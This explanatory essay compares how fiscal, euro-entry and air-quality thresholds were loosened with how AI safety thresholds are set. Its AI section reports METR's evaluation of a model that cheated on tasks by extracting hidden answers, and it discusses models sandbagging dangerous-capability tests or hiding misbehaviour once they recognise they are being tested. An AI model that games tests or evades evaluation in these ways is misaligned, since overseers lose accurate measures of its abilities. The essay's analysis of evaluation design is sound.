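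None of this excuses the missing data, and people who read Eurostat's footnotes had some warning, because Eurostat twice declined to certify the Greek figures in 2002. But it had no power to audit a country's accounts. Each government compiled its own figures, and Eurostat could only ask questions and add reservations. Eurostat also made mistakes. In March 2001 it raised the Greek deficit for 1998 from 2.5% to 3.2% to fit the new standard, but that September it published 2.4% because it had failed to carry the correction over.

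The European Commission (2004) found weaknesses in Greece's reporting, Eurostat's work and the wider reporting system. Revisions continued in March 2005, when Eurostat reported that Greek hospitals had left bills unrecorded and that it could not validate Italy's figures either. Public Finance Focus' *Below the line* described Greece as an extreme case of a wider problem, because the same patterns appear in the data even when Greece is excluded.

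### A deficit that nobody can observe

Auditors can check an ordinary deficit against bills and bank records, but some fiscal rules instead use the structural deficit, an estimate of what the deficit would be if the economy were running at its normal level. The advantage of this measure is that it adjusts for recessions. In a recession, tax receipts fall and the ordinary deficit grows, so a fixed limit on it forces cuts at the worst time. Von Hagen and Wolff also found the most creative accounting under these conditions.

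To calculate a structural deficit, economists need the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce at normal capacity. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a rule limits the structural deficit to 2.5% of GDP and that each point of lost output adds half a point to the deficit:

structural deficit = actual deficit − 0.5 × shortfall in output

A country has an actual deficit of 3%, and economists estimate that its output is 2% below normal. Its structural deficit is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2%, so it meets the limit. Two years later, the economists lower their estimate of normal output and conclude that the shortfall was only 0.5%. The structural deficit for the same year is now 2.75%, which breaches the limit, although the government's spending and receipts for that year have not changed.

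Revisions of this kind are hard to avoid. Nobody can observe an economy's normal capacity, so economists infer it from a trend, and their estimate for this year depends partly on what happens in later years. If a slump lasts, they judge more of it to be permanent. The estimate also depends on the method. The European Commission has used one method that models the economy's capacity and another that fits a smooth trend to past output.

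Unusual tax receipts add a further error. *Asset Price Cycles, “One-Off” Factors and Structural Budget Balances*, published by the OECD, found that revenue in the late 1990s grew faster than output and tax changes could explain. In some countries this moved the cyclically adjusted budget balance by around half a point of GDP from one year to the next. Another OECD paper, *Accounting for One-off Operations when Assessing Underlying Fiscal Positions*, proposes removing one-off measures mechanically by treating any departure of net capital transfers from their trend as a one-off, which avoids case-by-case decisions. Someone still has to choose the trend, but can do so before knowing which government it will help.

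### One AI model with three time horizons

METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

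METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, by counting such attempts as failures, by discarding them and by counting them as successes.

Suppose a developer had promised to add safeguards to any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. No developer has made this promise, but whether a model reached that threshold would depend heavily on how the tests were scored. It would also depend on whether the rule used METR's best estimate or its 95% confidence interval, the range that allows for chance in the test results.

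| How METR scores cheating | Best estimate | 95% range | Crossed, by best estimate? | Crossed, if the whole range must reach 40 hours? | Crossed, if any of the range reaches 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No | Yes, barely |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | none given | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

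A developer that had written only "40 hours" could defend either answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the developer the most favourable result. A good argument for this method is that a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But the method also makes a model that cheats more appear less capable, so the developer of an untrustworthy model could more easily stay under the threshold. Stealing a hidden answer also takes some skill, which matters if the threshold is meant to guard against cyberattacks.

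Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the range rose to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improving AI. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in what models can do. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on expert judgement, and METR could not have reached it under a rule that contained only a number.

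A wide range does not always affect the result. METR had earlier estimated the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is far below 40 hours, so the uncertainty would not have changed the result under the rule. Measurement choices matter most when a model is close to the threshold, which is also when the developer has most to gain from them.

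### Elicitation, buffers and evaluation awareness

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, which includes writing good prompts, supplying tools and allowing enough computation. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so a developer can stay under a capability threshold by testing with less effort, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell. Refusals have a similar effect, because a model that declines a dangerous task scores the same as one that cannot do it. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions could have changed the result in the table.

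A safety buffer, the gap between the level at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous, allows for some of these errors and for progress between tests. Suppose the dangerous level is 40 hours, time horizons double every four months and the developer tests every six months. The time horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, so the developer would have to act at 40 / 2.8, or about 14 hours. If better elicitation could also raise the result by half, the developer would have to act at about 9.4 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have exceeded that threshold even on METR's lowest estimate.

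A buffer biases the decision towards acting too early. Some models will get safeguards they did not need, and the developer pays for them, so it has a reason to shrink the buffer. Shrinking the buffer relaxes the threshold even if the dangerous level stays at 40 hours. Anthropic's first policy contained a numerical buffer, which the company later removed.

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that someone is testing it. Such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave unusually well on a test of honesty. In both cases the result understates the risk. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about the evaluation and its own situation, though this does not show that the model deliberately underperformed.

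METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for any threshold on bad behaviour, such as xAI's limit on dishonesty, because a model could get the same passing score by becoming more honest or by becoming better at recognising the test.

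### The grey zone

Even careful testing may not show whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but also cannot make a convincing case that it is high. He expects developers to remain in this zone for a long time.

Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for model weights. Anthropic activated them because it no longer felt able to argue convincingly that the risk was low. It then tried to find out whether the risk was high, partly through a well-funded randomised controlled trial. Such trials usually assign people at random to work with or without a model and compare how well they do. More than nine months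 after the decision, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The trial's results were not yet out. AI develops so quickly that a developer may have replaced a model before it gets an answer.

When tests cannot show whether the risk is high or low, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. A rule that requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the risk is low would require them in this case, but a rule that requires them only once someone has shown that the risk is high would not. Both rules can use the same threshold and the same tests, so a developer that switches from the first to the second relaxes its framework considerably without changing any number in it.

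Anthropic chose caution in 2025, when it could put the safeguards in place. Its next thresholds were harder, because crossing them would have implied a pause. Karnofsky recalls feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he considered the pressure harmful. He argues that staff can report risks more honestly when a finding doesn't automatically lead to a drastic consequence.

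The fiscal evidence supports Karnofsky's account of the pressure on measurement, since governments used more creative accounting when the deficit limit was binding. It gives less support to his remedy of removing the consequence, which may make the measurement more honest but also removes much of the reason for having a threshold. Another option is to keep the consequence and assign the measurement to someone whom the result does not affect. Karnofsky also wants more outside review, but he warns that suitable reviewers are hard to find and that a company has little recourse if one treats it unfairly.

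### What to fix before the result is known

Someone writing a threshold can remove much of this room for judgement by settling four matters before anyone has seen a result.

1. Fix the instrument. Name the test and its version, the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and the way to score cheating. The test should extend well beyond the threshold. METR's tasks last up to a day, so they can't support a rule set at 40 hours. Tests wear out, and whoever replaces one should do it before the next model arrives and run both versions on the same older model. Everyone can then see how much of a change in the score comes from the new test.

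2. Fix the error margin. Say whether the best estimate, the whole range or any part of the range has to reach the threshold. Set a maximum width for the range as well, beyond which the test has failed. A range from 13 to 11,400 hours should count as a failed test.

3. Fix the tie-breaking rule. Say what happens if the test fails, if two methods disagree or if the evidence falls in the grey zone. A developer could treat the threshold as crossed when the consequence is a safeguard that it can later remove, and ask for stronger evidence before a long pause. The rule should also cover later corrections, because Greece was already using the euro when Eurostat published the revised figures.

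4. Fix the measurer. Choose someone who neither gains nor loses from the result, and give them access to the underlying data and the right to publish. Eurostat lacked the power to audit. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve its post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR itself warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

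## How high-debt countries were admitted to the euro

In 1998, Belgium and Italy owed about twice the 60% limit, and nobody disputed this. The other governments could still admit them to the euro because of how they interpreted a few words in the treaty.

### The convergence criteria

The treaty's entry conditions, known as the convergence criteria, tested whether the applicants' economies had become similar enough to share a currency. Each country had to make its central bank independent and meet four criteria:

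- **Inflation.** Average inflation over the past year could be no more than 1.5 percentage points above that of, "at most", the three best-performing member states.
- **Government finances.** The country could not be under a decision by EU ministers that it had an excessive deficit. Ministers judged this against the 3% and 60% reference values.
- **Exchange rate.** The currency had to stay within the "normal fluctuation margins" of Europe's exchange-rate mechanism (ERM) for at least two years, without severe tensions. The ERM gave each currency a central rate against the others and a band around it. The country could not devalue on its own initiative in that time.
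- **Long-term interest rates.** These could be no more than 2 points above the rates in the three countries with the best inflation record.

The treaty allowed exceptions to both fiscal limits. A deficit above 3% could pass if it had fallen substantially and continuously, or if the excess was exceptional and temporary, but either way it had to be close to 3%. A debt above 60% could pass if it was "sufficiently diminishing and approaching the reference value at a satisfactory pace". The debt did not have to be close to 60%, and the treaty set no required rate of decline and no deadline for reaching the limit.

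### The eleven countries

The table combines the Bundesbank's figures with projections from *Euro 1999* (1998), the report in which the European Commission recommended all eleven countries for membership.

| Country | Deficit, 1997 (% of GDP) | Debt, 1997 (% of GDP) | Debt above 60%? | Change in debt, 1996–97 (points) | Year debt was projected to fall below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2.5 | 66.1 | Yes | −3.4 | 2004 |
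| Belgium | 2.1 | 122.2 | Yes | −4.7 | 2011 |
| Finland | 0.9 | 55.8 | No | −1.8 | – |
| France | 3.0 | 58.0 | No | +2.4 | – |
| Germany | 2.7 | 61.3 | Yes | +0.8 | 2001 |
| Ireland | surplus of 0.9 | 66.3 | Yes | −6.4 | 1998 |
| Italy | 2.7 | 121.6 | Yes | −2.4 | 2016 |
| Luxembourg | surplus of 1.7 | 6.7 | No | +0.1 | – |
| Netherlands | 1.4 | 72.1 | Yes | −5.0 | 2002 |
| Portugal | 2.5 | 62.0 | Yes | −3.0 | 1998 |
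| Spain | 2.6 | 68.8 | Yes | −1.3 | 2003 |

Of the eleven countries, only Finland, France and Luxembourg were within the 60% debt limit. The other eight needed the qualifier.

Germany's admission is the hardest to reconcile with the wording. Its debt was barely above 60%, but it had risen every year since 1991, including 1997, so it was not diminishing. The European Commission explained that Germany had taken on large debts through reunification and would otherwise have been well below the limit. It also forecast that the debt would fall by 0.1 points in 1998. Germany would have failed under the narrow and strict reading of the criteria that its parliament had asked for.

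### The decision on Belgium and Italy

The Commission based its case for Belgium on the country's record of reducing debt. Belgian debt had fallen every year since 1993, by a total of 13 percentage points of GDP, and the yearly fall had grown from 1.7 points to 4.7. Belgium's primary surplus, the budget balance before interest payments, was 5.8% of GDP, when 2.7% would have been enough to stop the debt ratio from rising. The government had also promised to keep the surplus at around 6%. But financial operations that could not be repeated, such as central bank gold sales and privatisations, reduced the debt by more than 4% of GDP in 1996 and 1997, almost half of the 9.1-point fall in those two years.

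Italy had a weaker record. Its debt had fallen by only 3.3 points since its peak in 1994, mostly in 1997. The Commission conceded that the decline was small and relied instead on a forecast that it would speed up. Its reasons were that interest costs were dropping, the economy was recovering and Italy had a primary surplus of 6.8% of GDP.

The Commission projected that Belgium would need 14 years and Italy 19 to bring their debt below 60% of GDP, assuming that both governments held their primary surpluses at the level forecast for 1999 throughout. It treated these timelines as satisfactory but did not say how long would have been too long.

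Two other institutions were more concerned about high debt. The European Monetary Institute (1998), the forerunner of the European Central Bank, wrote that countries with debts above 100% of GDP would need "substantial fiscal surpluses" over an extended period, and that they had been running significant deficits.

The Bundesbank calculated that, to reach debt of 60% of GDP within ten years with nominal growth of 4.5% a year, Belgium would have needed an overall surplus of 2.3% of GDP every year and Italy one of 2.2%. Belgium had a deficit of 2.1% and Italy one of 2.7%, so each was more than four points short, and both expected to keep running deficits until at least 2000. The Bundesbank acknowledged that the treaty set no time limit but argued that countries could not put off the adjustment indefinitely. It had "serious concern" about both countries, which only further firm commitments could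 remove. Even so, it judged that the monetary union could justifiably start in 1999, and it called the choice of members "a political decision".

The German government took up the demand for commitments. Karacs (1998), in *Bundesbank taxes Italy and Belgium over huge debts*, reported that Theo Waigel, the finance minister, wanted binding guarantees from both countries. Ideally, Germany wanted the Italian parliament to adopt a three-year debt-reduction plan.

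The European Monetary Institute and the Bundesbank could only advise. On 1 May 1998 the EU's finance ministers voted to lift the excessive-deficit decisions against nine countries, including Belgium, Italy and Germany. The treaty barred a country from voting on its own case but not on the others. Eleven of the fifteen member states had debts above 60% of GDP, so most of the voters had an interest in a generous reading of the debt criterion. The ministers welcomed the "significant progress" that all member states had made towards stable prices and sounder public finances in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration by the Council (Ecofin) and the Ministers meeting in that Council* (1998), issued the same day.

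The European Parliament gave its opinion on 2 May, and the heads of state or government took the final decision on 3 May. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 May 1998 in accordance with Article 109j(4)* (1998) contains no debt figure for any country. For Belgium and Italy, which both had debt above 60% of GDP, it records only that neither was under an excessive-deficit decision, which had been true for two days.

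The debt limit mattered little and kept no country out on its own, as the treatment of Greece shows. Greek debt was 108.7% of GDP, lower than Belgium's or Italy's. It had fallen by 2.9 points in 1997, faster than Italy's, and the European Commission projected that it would drop below 60% in 2007, nine years before Italy's. But Greece had a reported deficit of 4.0%, and the Commission recommended keeping in place the decision that Greece had an excessive deficit. Greece also failed the other three criteria.

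Belgium kept reducing its debt for a while, to 117.5% of GDP in 1998 (European Commission, 1999) and below 90% by 2007. The financial crisis then pushed it back up, and in 2011, when it was supposed to drop below 60%, it was above 100%. In 2016, Italy's target year, Italian debt was above 130%, higher than when Italy was admitted. The crisis explains part of this, but a projection that depends on nearly twenty years of large surpluses is likely to span at least one recession.

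### The exchange-rate criterion

When governments agreed the treaty, the ERM's normal margins were 2.25% on either side of a currency's central rate. In August 1993, after heavy speculation against several currencies, ministers and central bank governors widened the margins to 15%. They called the change temporary, but it was still in force in 1998. The treaty referred to "normal" margins without giving a figure, so someone had to decide whether "normal" now meant 2.25% or 15%.

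The two readings allow very different falls in a currency's value. A currency that dropped from the top of its band to the bottom would lose about 4% of its value under the old margins and about 26% under the new ones.

The European Commission held that widening the band had "modified the framework" for judging stability. The Bundesbank still drew the old 2.25% band on its charts and found that most currencies had stayed inside it most of the time. The European Monetary Institute put the largest departure among the long-standing members at 3.5%, excluding the Irish pound, which had risen well above its central rates. Several currencies would have failed a strict 2.25% test, but mostly because of brief, small movements.

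Italy and Finland had a bigger problem because the treaty required two years in the ERM. During the two-year review period, which ended in February 1998, Finland had been a member for about 16 months and Italy for about 15. The Council of the European Union acknowledged this but passed both countries because their currencies had shown "sufficient stability" over the whole two years. Yet before rejoining, the lira had been as much as 7.6% below its future central rate against one ERM currency, and the Finnish markka had been as much as 6.5% below. Such movements could pass as stable under a 15% margin but not under a 2.25% one, so the wider margin made it easier to excuse the missing months.

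Sweden met the inflation, fiscal and interest-rate criteria, but the Council refused to admit it because it had never joined the ERM and its central bank law was incompatible with the treaty. Governments were willing to shorten the required two years of ERM membership but not to waive the requirement.

### Lithuania, Croatia and Bulgaria

Lithuania applied to adopt the euro from January 2007. Its debt was under 20% of GDP and its deficit was well below 3%. The Commission concluded that it did not qualify because its average inflation over the year to March 2006 was 2.7%, above the limit of 2.6%. Two of the three countries used to calculate that limit, Sweden and Poland, did not use the euro. Lithuania had to wait until 2015 to join.

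Italy was admitted with debt 61.6 percentage points over the limit, while Lithuania was kept out with inflation a tenth of a point over the limit. These thresholds were of different kinds, since the debt limit came with a qualifier that allowed a country to exceed it, while the inflation limit was a number produced by a formula. The Commission also expected Lithuanian inflation to rise, and it did, to about 11% in 2008. Many people have nonetheless concluded from cases like this that the EU is strict with small countries and lenient with large ones.

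The two-year ERM rule allows a fairer test, because large and small applicants can be compared on the same criterion. In 2006 the Commission found that 18 months in the mechanism was not enough for Cyprus, Malta and Latvia, although 15 months had been enough for Italy. That seems to support the claim that large countries were treated more leniently, but Finland, with about five million people, also benefited from the lenient reading in 1998. Belgium is not a large country either, and it received the most generous reading of the debt limit along with Italy.

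Ireland is another small country that benefited. Its debt was 96.3% of GDP in 1993, but ministers never declared its deficit excessive afterwards. They must have accepted that the debt was falling fast enough, which in this case was true.

Croatia shows that even the inflation formula leaves some room for interpretation. In 2022 its average inflation was 4.7%, and the limit was 4.9%. The Commission and the European Central Bank had left Malta and Portugal out of the calculation because they judged that exceptional factors had held down inflation there. If they had included both, the limit would have been about 4.1% and Croatia would have failed. The institutions had already left out Greece, Bulgaria and Cyprus for similar reasons in 2014. The treaty's phrase "at most, the three best performing" does not mention exceptional factors, so the institutions have to judge what counts as one.

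Bulgaria met the inflation limit without such help. When the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the adoption by Bulgaria* (2025), Bulgarian inflation was 2.7% and the limit was 2.8%. Lithuania had missed the limit by the same margin of 0.1 percentage points.

Size therefore explains these decisions poorly. The consequences of a refusal for the people deciding explain them better. In 1998, refusing Italy would have meant starting the euro without one of its largest economies. Refusing Belgium would have split it from Luxembourg, with which it already shared a monetary union. Refusing Lithuania in 2006 had little effect on existing members, because the euro already existed and Lithuania could apply again. But there are too few cases to separate this explanation from the difference in wording, and Croatia does not fit it well, because existing members could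 have asked it to wait too.

### The arguments for and against the 1998 reading

Defenders of the decision can point out that the treaty allowed it. The negotiators had added the qualifier because of high-debt countries such as Belgium and Italy, so using it to admit them was hardly an abuse. The treaty also told ministers to assess a country's overall situation, not just its deficit and debt ratios.

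They can also argue that the rule was meant to make debt fall. Neither Belgium nor Italy could have reached 60% in time, but a government could start reducing its debt, and Italy had cut its deficit from 9.5% of GDP in 1993 to 2.7% in 1997. Ireland had also shown that a high debt could fall quickly, though unusually fast growth helped. Its debt was around 115% of GDP in 1987, and the Commission expected it to be below 60% eleven years later.

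Refusing entry might also have undone some of the progress. The Bundesbank observed that interest rates had fallen steeply in some countries partly because investors expected them to join. The lower rates had made it easier, and in some cases possible, for those countries to meet the deficit criterion. If governments had turned Italy away, its interest rates and deficit would probably have risen.

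Critics can use the same observation against the decision. If Italy met the deficit limit partly because investors expected it to join the euro, meeting the limit was weak evidence that Italy could manage its finances without that help. One-off measures also lowered the deficit by 1% of GDP in 1997, which weakens the evidence further.

The simplest criticism was that some countries' debt was too far above the limit. In the House of Commons in April 1998, an MP named Brady argued that Belgium and Italy both had more than twice the acceptable debt and that admitting them would help make the euro a soft currency (Hansard, 1998). The Independent's *They're in* also said that both countries had missed the debt criterion by a long way, but judged that little fudging had been needed overall and that excluding the two was politically impossible.

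The defenders are right that the treaty permitted a generous reading for Belgium, whose debt had fallen steadily for four years. Their argument is much weaker for Italy, where the Commission relied mostly on future falls, and it fails for Germany, whose debt was rising. The critics' strongest point is that nobody said what would have counted as failure. If 19 years was a satisfactory pace and a small increase was acceptable, it is hard to say which debt would have broken the rule.

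### Putting a rate on the qualifier

Words such as "sufficiently" and "satisfactory" leave the decision to whoever interprets them. In 1998 that meant governments that wanted the euro to start on time, many of which needed a generous interpretation themselves. The Bundesbank tried to supply the missing number by calculating what a ten-year path would require, but it had to add that this was not a new demand, because the treaty gave it no basis for one.

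The EU added a rate in December 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis. A country with a debt above 60% of GDP now had to reduce the excess by one twentieth a year on average, over three past years or over a three-year period that included forecasts. In its simplest form, the rule is:

highest debt allowed next year = 60 + 0.95 × (this year's debt − 60)

Applying this simple version to the three years before the 1998 decision gives different answers for Belgium and Italy.

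| Country | Debt in 1994 (% of GDP) | Highest debt allowed in 1997 | Actual debt in 1997 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 133.5 | 123.0 | 122.2 | Pass |
| Italy | 124.9 | 115.6 | 121.6 | Fail |

The treaty's wording allowed the Commission to describe both countries as making enough progress. If the treaty had set a required rate of debt reduction, Italy would have failed the test and the other country would have passed, so governments that still wanted to admit Italy would have had to make an open exception.

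Belgium passes only if one-off measures count as debt reduction. Without the gold sales, privatisations and other financial operations of 1996 and 1997, its debt would have been above 126% of GDP and it would have failed too. A rule that allows a threshold to be exceeded as long as the figure is falling at a set rate therefore needs to specify whether one-off measures count.

The rate was not especially demanding. It applied to the remaining excess, so the required reduction got smaller every year. If Belgium had followed the rule exactly, starting from its 1997 debt, its debt would still have been about 90% of GDP in 2011, the year the Commission had projected it would drop below 60%.

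The rate still left some room for discretion. A later European Commission report on Belgium quotes the current treaty, which still contains the words "sufficiently diminishing" and "satisfactory pace". If a country misses a limit, the Commission must consider "all other relevant factors" before it recommends any action. Anyone could check whether a government had met the rate, but a government that missed it could still argue that it should face no consequences.

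In 2024 the EU replaced the one-twentieth rule with spending plans for each country and a slower minimum reduction. For a debt of 135% of GDP, the old rule required a fall of 3.75 percentage points in the first year. The new minimum for debts above 90% is an average of one point a year. This is a large relaxation, and its size can be calculated because both rules specify a rate.

Qualifiers such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" leave the same gap in AI safety frameworks. A drafter who can't yet justify a numerical limit for the risk can still set one for something easier to measure, such as the share of attacks on a model's safeguards that may succeed in a named test. The drafter can also set a deadline for the developer to meet that limit. If the developer later needs a looser limit, it will have to change the number publicly.

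## Postponing the deadline

Most thresholds come with a deadline, which is often easier to change than the number. Postponing it gives opponents immediate relief while letting supporters keep their number. Nobody has to argue in public that dirtier air is healthy or that a larger deficit is desirable, and the legislators who vote for a distant deadline may have left office by the time it arrives. If they keep the original deadline, particular cities, programmes or companies will soon face a penalty that was abstract when the law passed.

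Postponing a deadline is still a relaxation. If a city has to meet an air-quality standard by 1987 instead of 1982, its residents may breathe substandard air for five more years. A postponement can lead to compliance if someone checks interim steps before the new date, if the party that must comply loses something by delaying, and if a second extension needs another public vote. Without such terms, the same people face the same decision later, after everyone has seen one deadline move.

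### Air-quality standards in the United States

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common pollutants that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The states must then plan how to meet these limits. In 1970 Congress gave them until 1975 to do so, or 1977 with extensions. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Chapter 4. Nonattainment*, describe this timetable as extremely optimistic.

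A state that finds an air quality standard too expensive to meet can't get the standard loosened for that reason, but it may get a later deadline. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that EPA may not consider the cost of meeting a standard when it sets one, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Issues Decision* (2001). Costs can still affect the deadline. Under the Clean Air Act's general rules, for example, EPA may give an area up to five extra years, based partly on which control measures are available and feasible.

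EPA has tightened the limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, while the deadlines for meeting it have moved back. The limit was 0.12 parts per million (ppm) averaged over one hour until 1997, when EPA replaced it with 0.08 ppm averaged over eight hours. EPA lowered that to 0.070 ppm in 2015. Deadlines for the 2015 limit run from 2021 to 2038, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2022).

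#### The 1977 extension

By 1977 many areas were far above the limits. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 1982, or to the end of 1987 for ozone and carbon monoxide if a state could not meet those limits by 1982. In return, states had to cut emissions every year and make existing large plants install reasonably available controls. They could allow a new large plant only if other plants in the area cut their emissions by more than the new plant would add. A state that refused faced a ban on building large new plants and could lose federal highway money.

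Congress gave little guidance on what should happen if an area accepted these demanding terms and still missed the date. As the end of 1987 approached, more than 60 metropolitan areas were going to miss the deadline. EPA proposed that these areas write new plans and cut emissions by at least 3% a year, although it could have read the law as requiring full sanctions. People disputed whether EPA had the authority to take this approach.

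The House of Representatives then voted 257 to 162 against an industry-backed extension to August 1989 and accepted an eight-month extension instead, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The final amendment barred EPA from imposing sanctions until 31 August 1988 but, as GAO's *Comments on EPA Authority to Designate or Re-Designate Nonattainment Areas* (1988) pointed out, did not change the deadline. The short period was meant to keep Congress under pressure to revise the law, but it ran out more than two years before Congress did so. Industry and the Reagan administration had blocked a revision for more than a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

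#### The 1990 extension

In November 1990 Congress replaced the single deadline for meeting the ozone standard with five, depending on how polluted an area was. More polluted areas got more time but had to accept stricter controls.

| Class | Ozone level (ppm) | Areas in 1990 | Time to meet the limit | Smallest plant counted as "major" (tons a year) | Cuts needed elsewhere per ton from a new major plant |
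|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.121–0.138 | 42 | 3 years | 100 | 1.1 tons |
| Moderate | 0.138–0.160 | 32 | 6 years | 100 | 1.15 tons |
| Serious | 0.160–0.180 | 14 | 9 years | 50 | 1.2 tons |
| Severe | 0.180–0.280 | 9 | 15 or 17 years | 25 | 1.3 tons |
| Extreme | 0.280 and above | 1 (Los Angeles) | 20 years | 10 | 1.5 tons |

A company that wanted to build a plant emitting 100 tons a year of ozone-forming compounds would have to find 110 tons of cuts at other plants if the site were in a marginal area, and 150 tons if it were in Los Angeles.

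Congress also added interim steps. All but the marginal areas generally had to cut these emissions by 15% within six years, and the three worst classes then had to cut them by about 3% a year. States had to check their progress every three years. If a serious or severe area fell behind, the state had to accept a stricter class for it, adopt extra measures or introduce an economic incentive such as emission fees.

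This time the law also set out what would happen to areas that missed the final date. A marginal, moderate or serious area moved automatically into the next higher class, while severe and extreme areas had to charge fees for excess emissions. EPA could otherwise extend an ozone deadline only twice, by one year each time. To qualify for an extension, the state had to have followed its plan, and the area had to have exceeded the limit no more than once in the previous year.

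Nobody knew how to make the air in Los Angeles clean enough, so its plan could rely on technologies that did not yet exist, except for the cuts due in the first ten years. The state also had to commit to backup measures in case the technologies failed. An AI developer could use a similar provision for a threshold that nobody yet knows how to meet, such as security against the most capable state attackers.

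The 1990 terms included interim steps and a penalty for delay, but they did not require a vote on further extensions. A moderate area that missed its 1996 deadline automatically got until 1999, and if it missed that too, it got until at least 2005. Congress relied on the stricter controls to discourage areas from missing deadlines.

That works only if regulators apply the controls on time. Garrett and Winner doubted that EPA could, because some states would have to submit up to a dozen plan revisions within three years. The Congressional Research Service later confirmed that late action by EPA and the states, as well as lawsuits, had often led to missed deadlines.

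Even so, the air improved. No area has been above the carbon monoxide limit since 2010. In 1990, 98 areas exceeded the ozone limit, and by July 2022, 49 exceeded a stricter one, most by a small margin. These figures don't separate the effect of the extension's terms from that of the tighter standards for cars and fuels that Congress also set in 1990.

The Whitman decision also kept these terms in force. EPA had planned to apply only the Act's more flexible general rules to its new ozone limit, but the Court held that it could not ignore the ozone-specific ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* (2001). Otherwise, EPA could have given areas more time to meet the limit without the stricter controls that Congress had attached to the extra time.

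### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit targets

In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to balance the federal budget by fiscal year 1991. The act set a ceiling on the deficit that fell every year. If officials forecast a deficit that exceeded the ceiling by more than a set margin, $10 billion in most years, the president had to order automatic spending cuts, known as a sequester. Half the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes, though Social Security and many others were exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) quotes Senator Phil Gramm as saying that the aim was to force a compromise through the threat of a sequester, never to trigger one.

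Deficit forecasts were well above the ceilings from the start. The table shows the ceilings alongside some official forecasts, not final deficits. The forecasts for 1986 and 1991 come from the White House, and the Congressional Budget Office made the one for 1987 soon after the Act passed.

| Fiscal year | Ceiling set in 1985 ($ billion) | Ceiling set in 1987 ($ billion) | Forecast deficit ($ billion) |
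|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 230.2 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 181 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | – |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | – |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | – |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 147.3 |
| 1992 | – | 28 | – |
| 1993 | – | 0 | – |

#### The 1987 revision

In 1987 Congress moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, because the targets had proved harder to meet than expected and because the Supreme Court had struck down the mechanism for triggering the sequester. The Court ruled in July 1986 that the mechanism improperly let an official of Congress compel the president to act.

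The final target was still zero, but the ceilings for 1988 to 1991 rose from a total of $216 billion to $444 billion, so the government could borrow $228 billion more over those four years. The ceiling fell by only $8 billion in 1989. It resumed falling by $36 billion a year in fiscal 1990, the first budget year to begin after the 1988 presidential election.

In return, Congress repaired the sequester by having the White House budget office trigger it, using the Congressional Budget Office's technical assumptions and methods. This restored the penalty for missing a target, but the interim yearly ceilings were still weak because officials measured the deficit with a single forecast in August. Congress could delay a payment until after the forecast, or sell an asset and count the proceeds.

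Congress had to vote for this extension, but the vote offered little protection because the legislators who would have had to cut spending could also change the date. Requiring a vote is a much stronger safeguard if the people voting are not bound by the threshold.

#### The 1990 replacement

In October 1990 the White House budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for fiscal 1991, more than twice the new ceiling. The law would have required cuts of 34.7% to defence programmes and 31.6% to other non-exempt programmes. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed instead on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years.

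The accompanying law capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to offset any new tax cut or benefit increase. The deficit targets remained in law, but officials would adjust them as the economy changed, so Congress could not breach them as long as it followed the other two rules. As a result, the government no longer had a binding date for balancing the budget.

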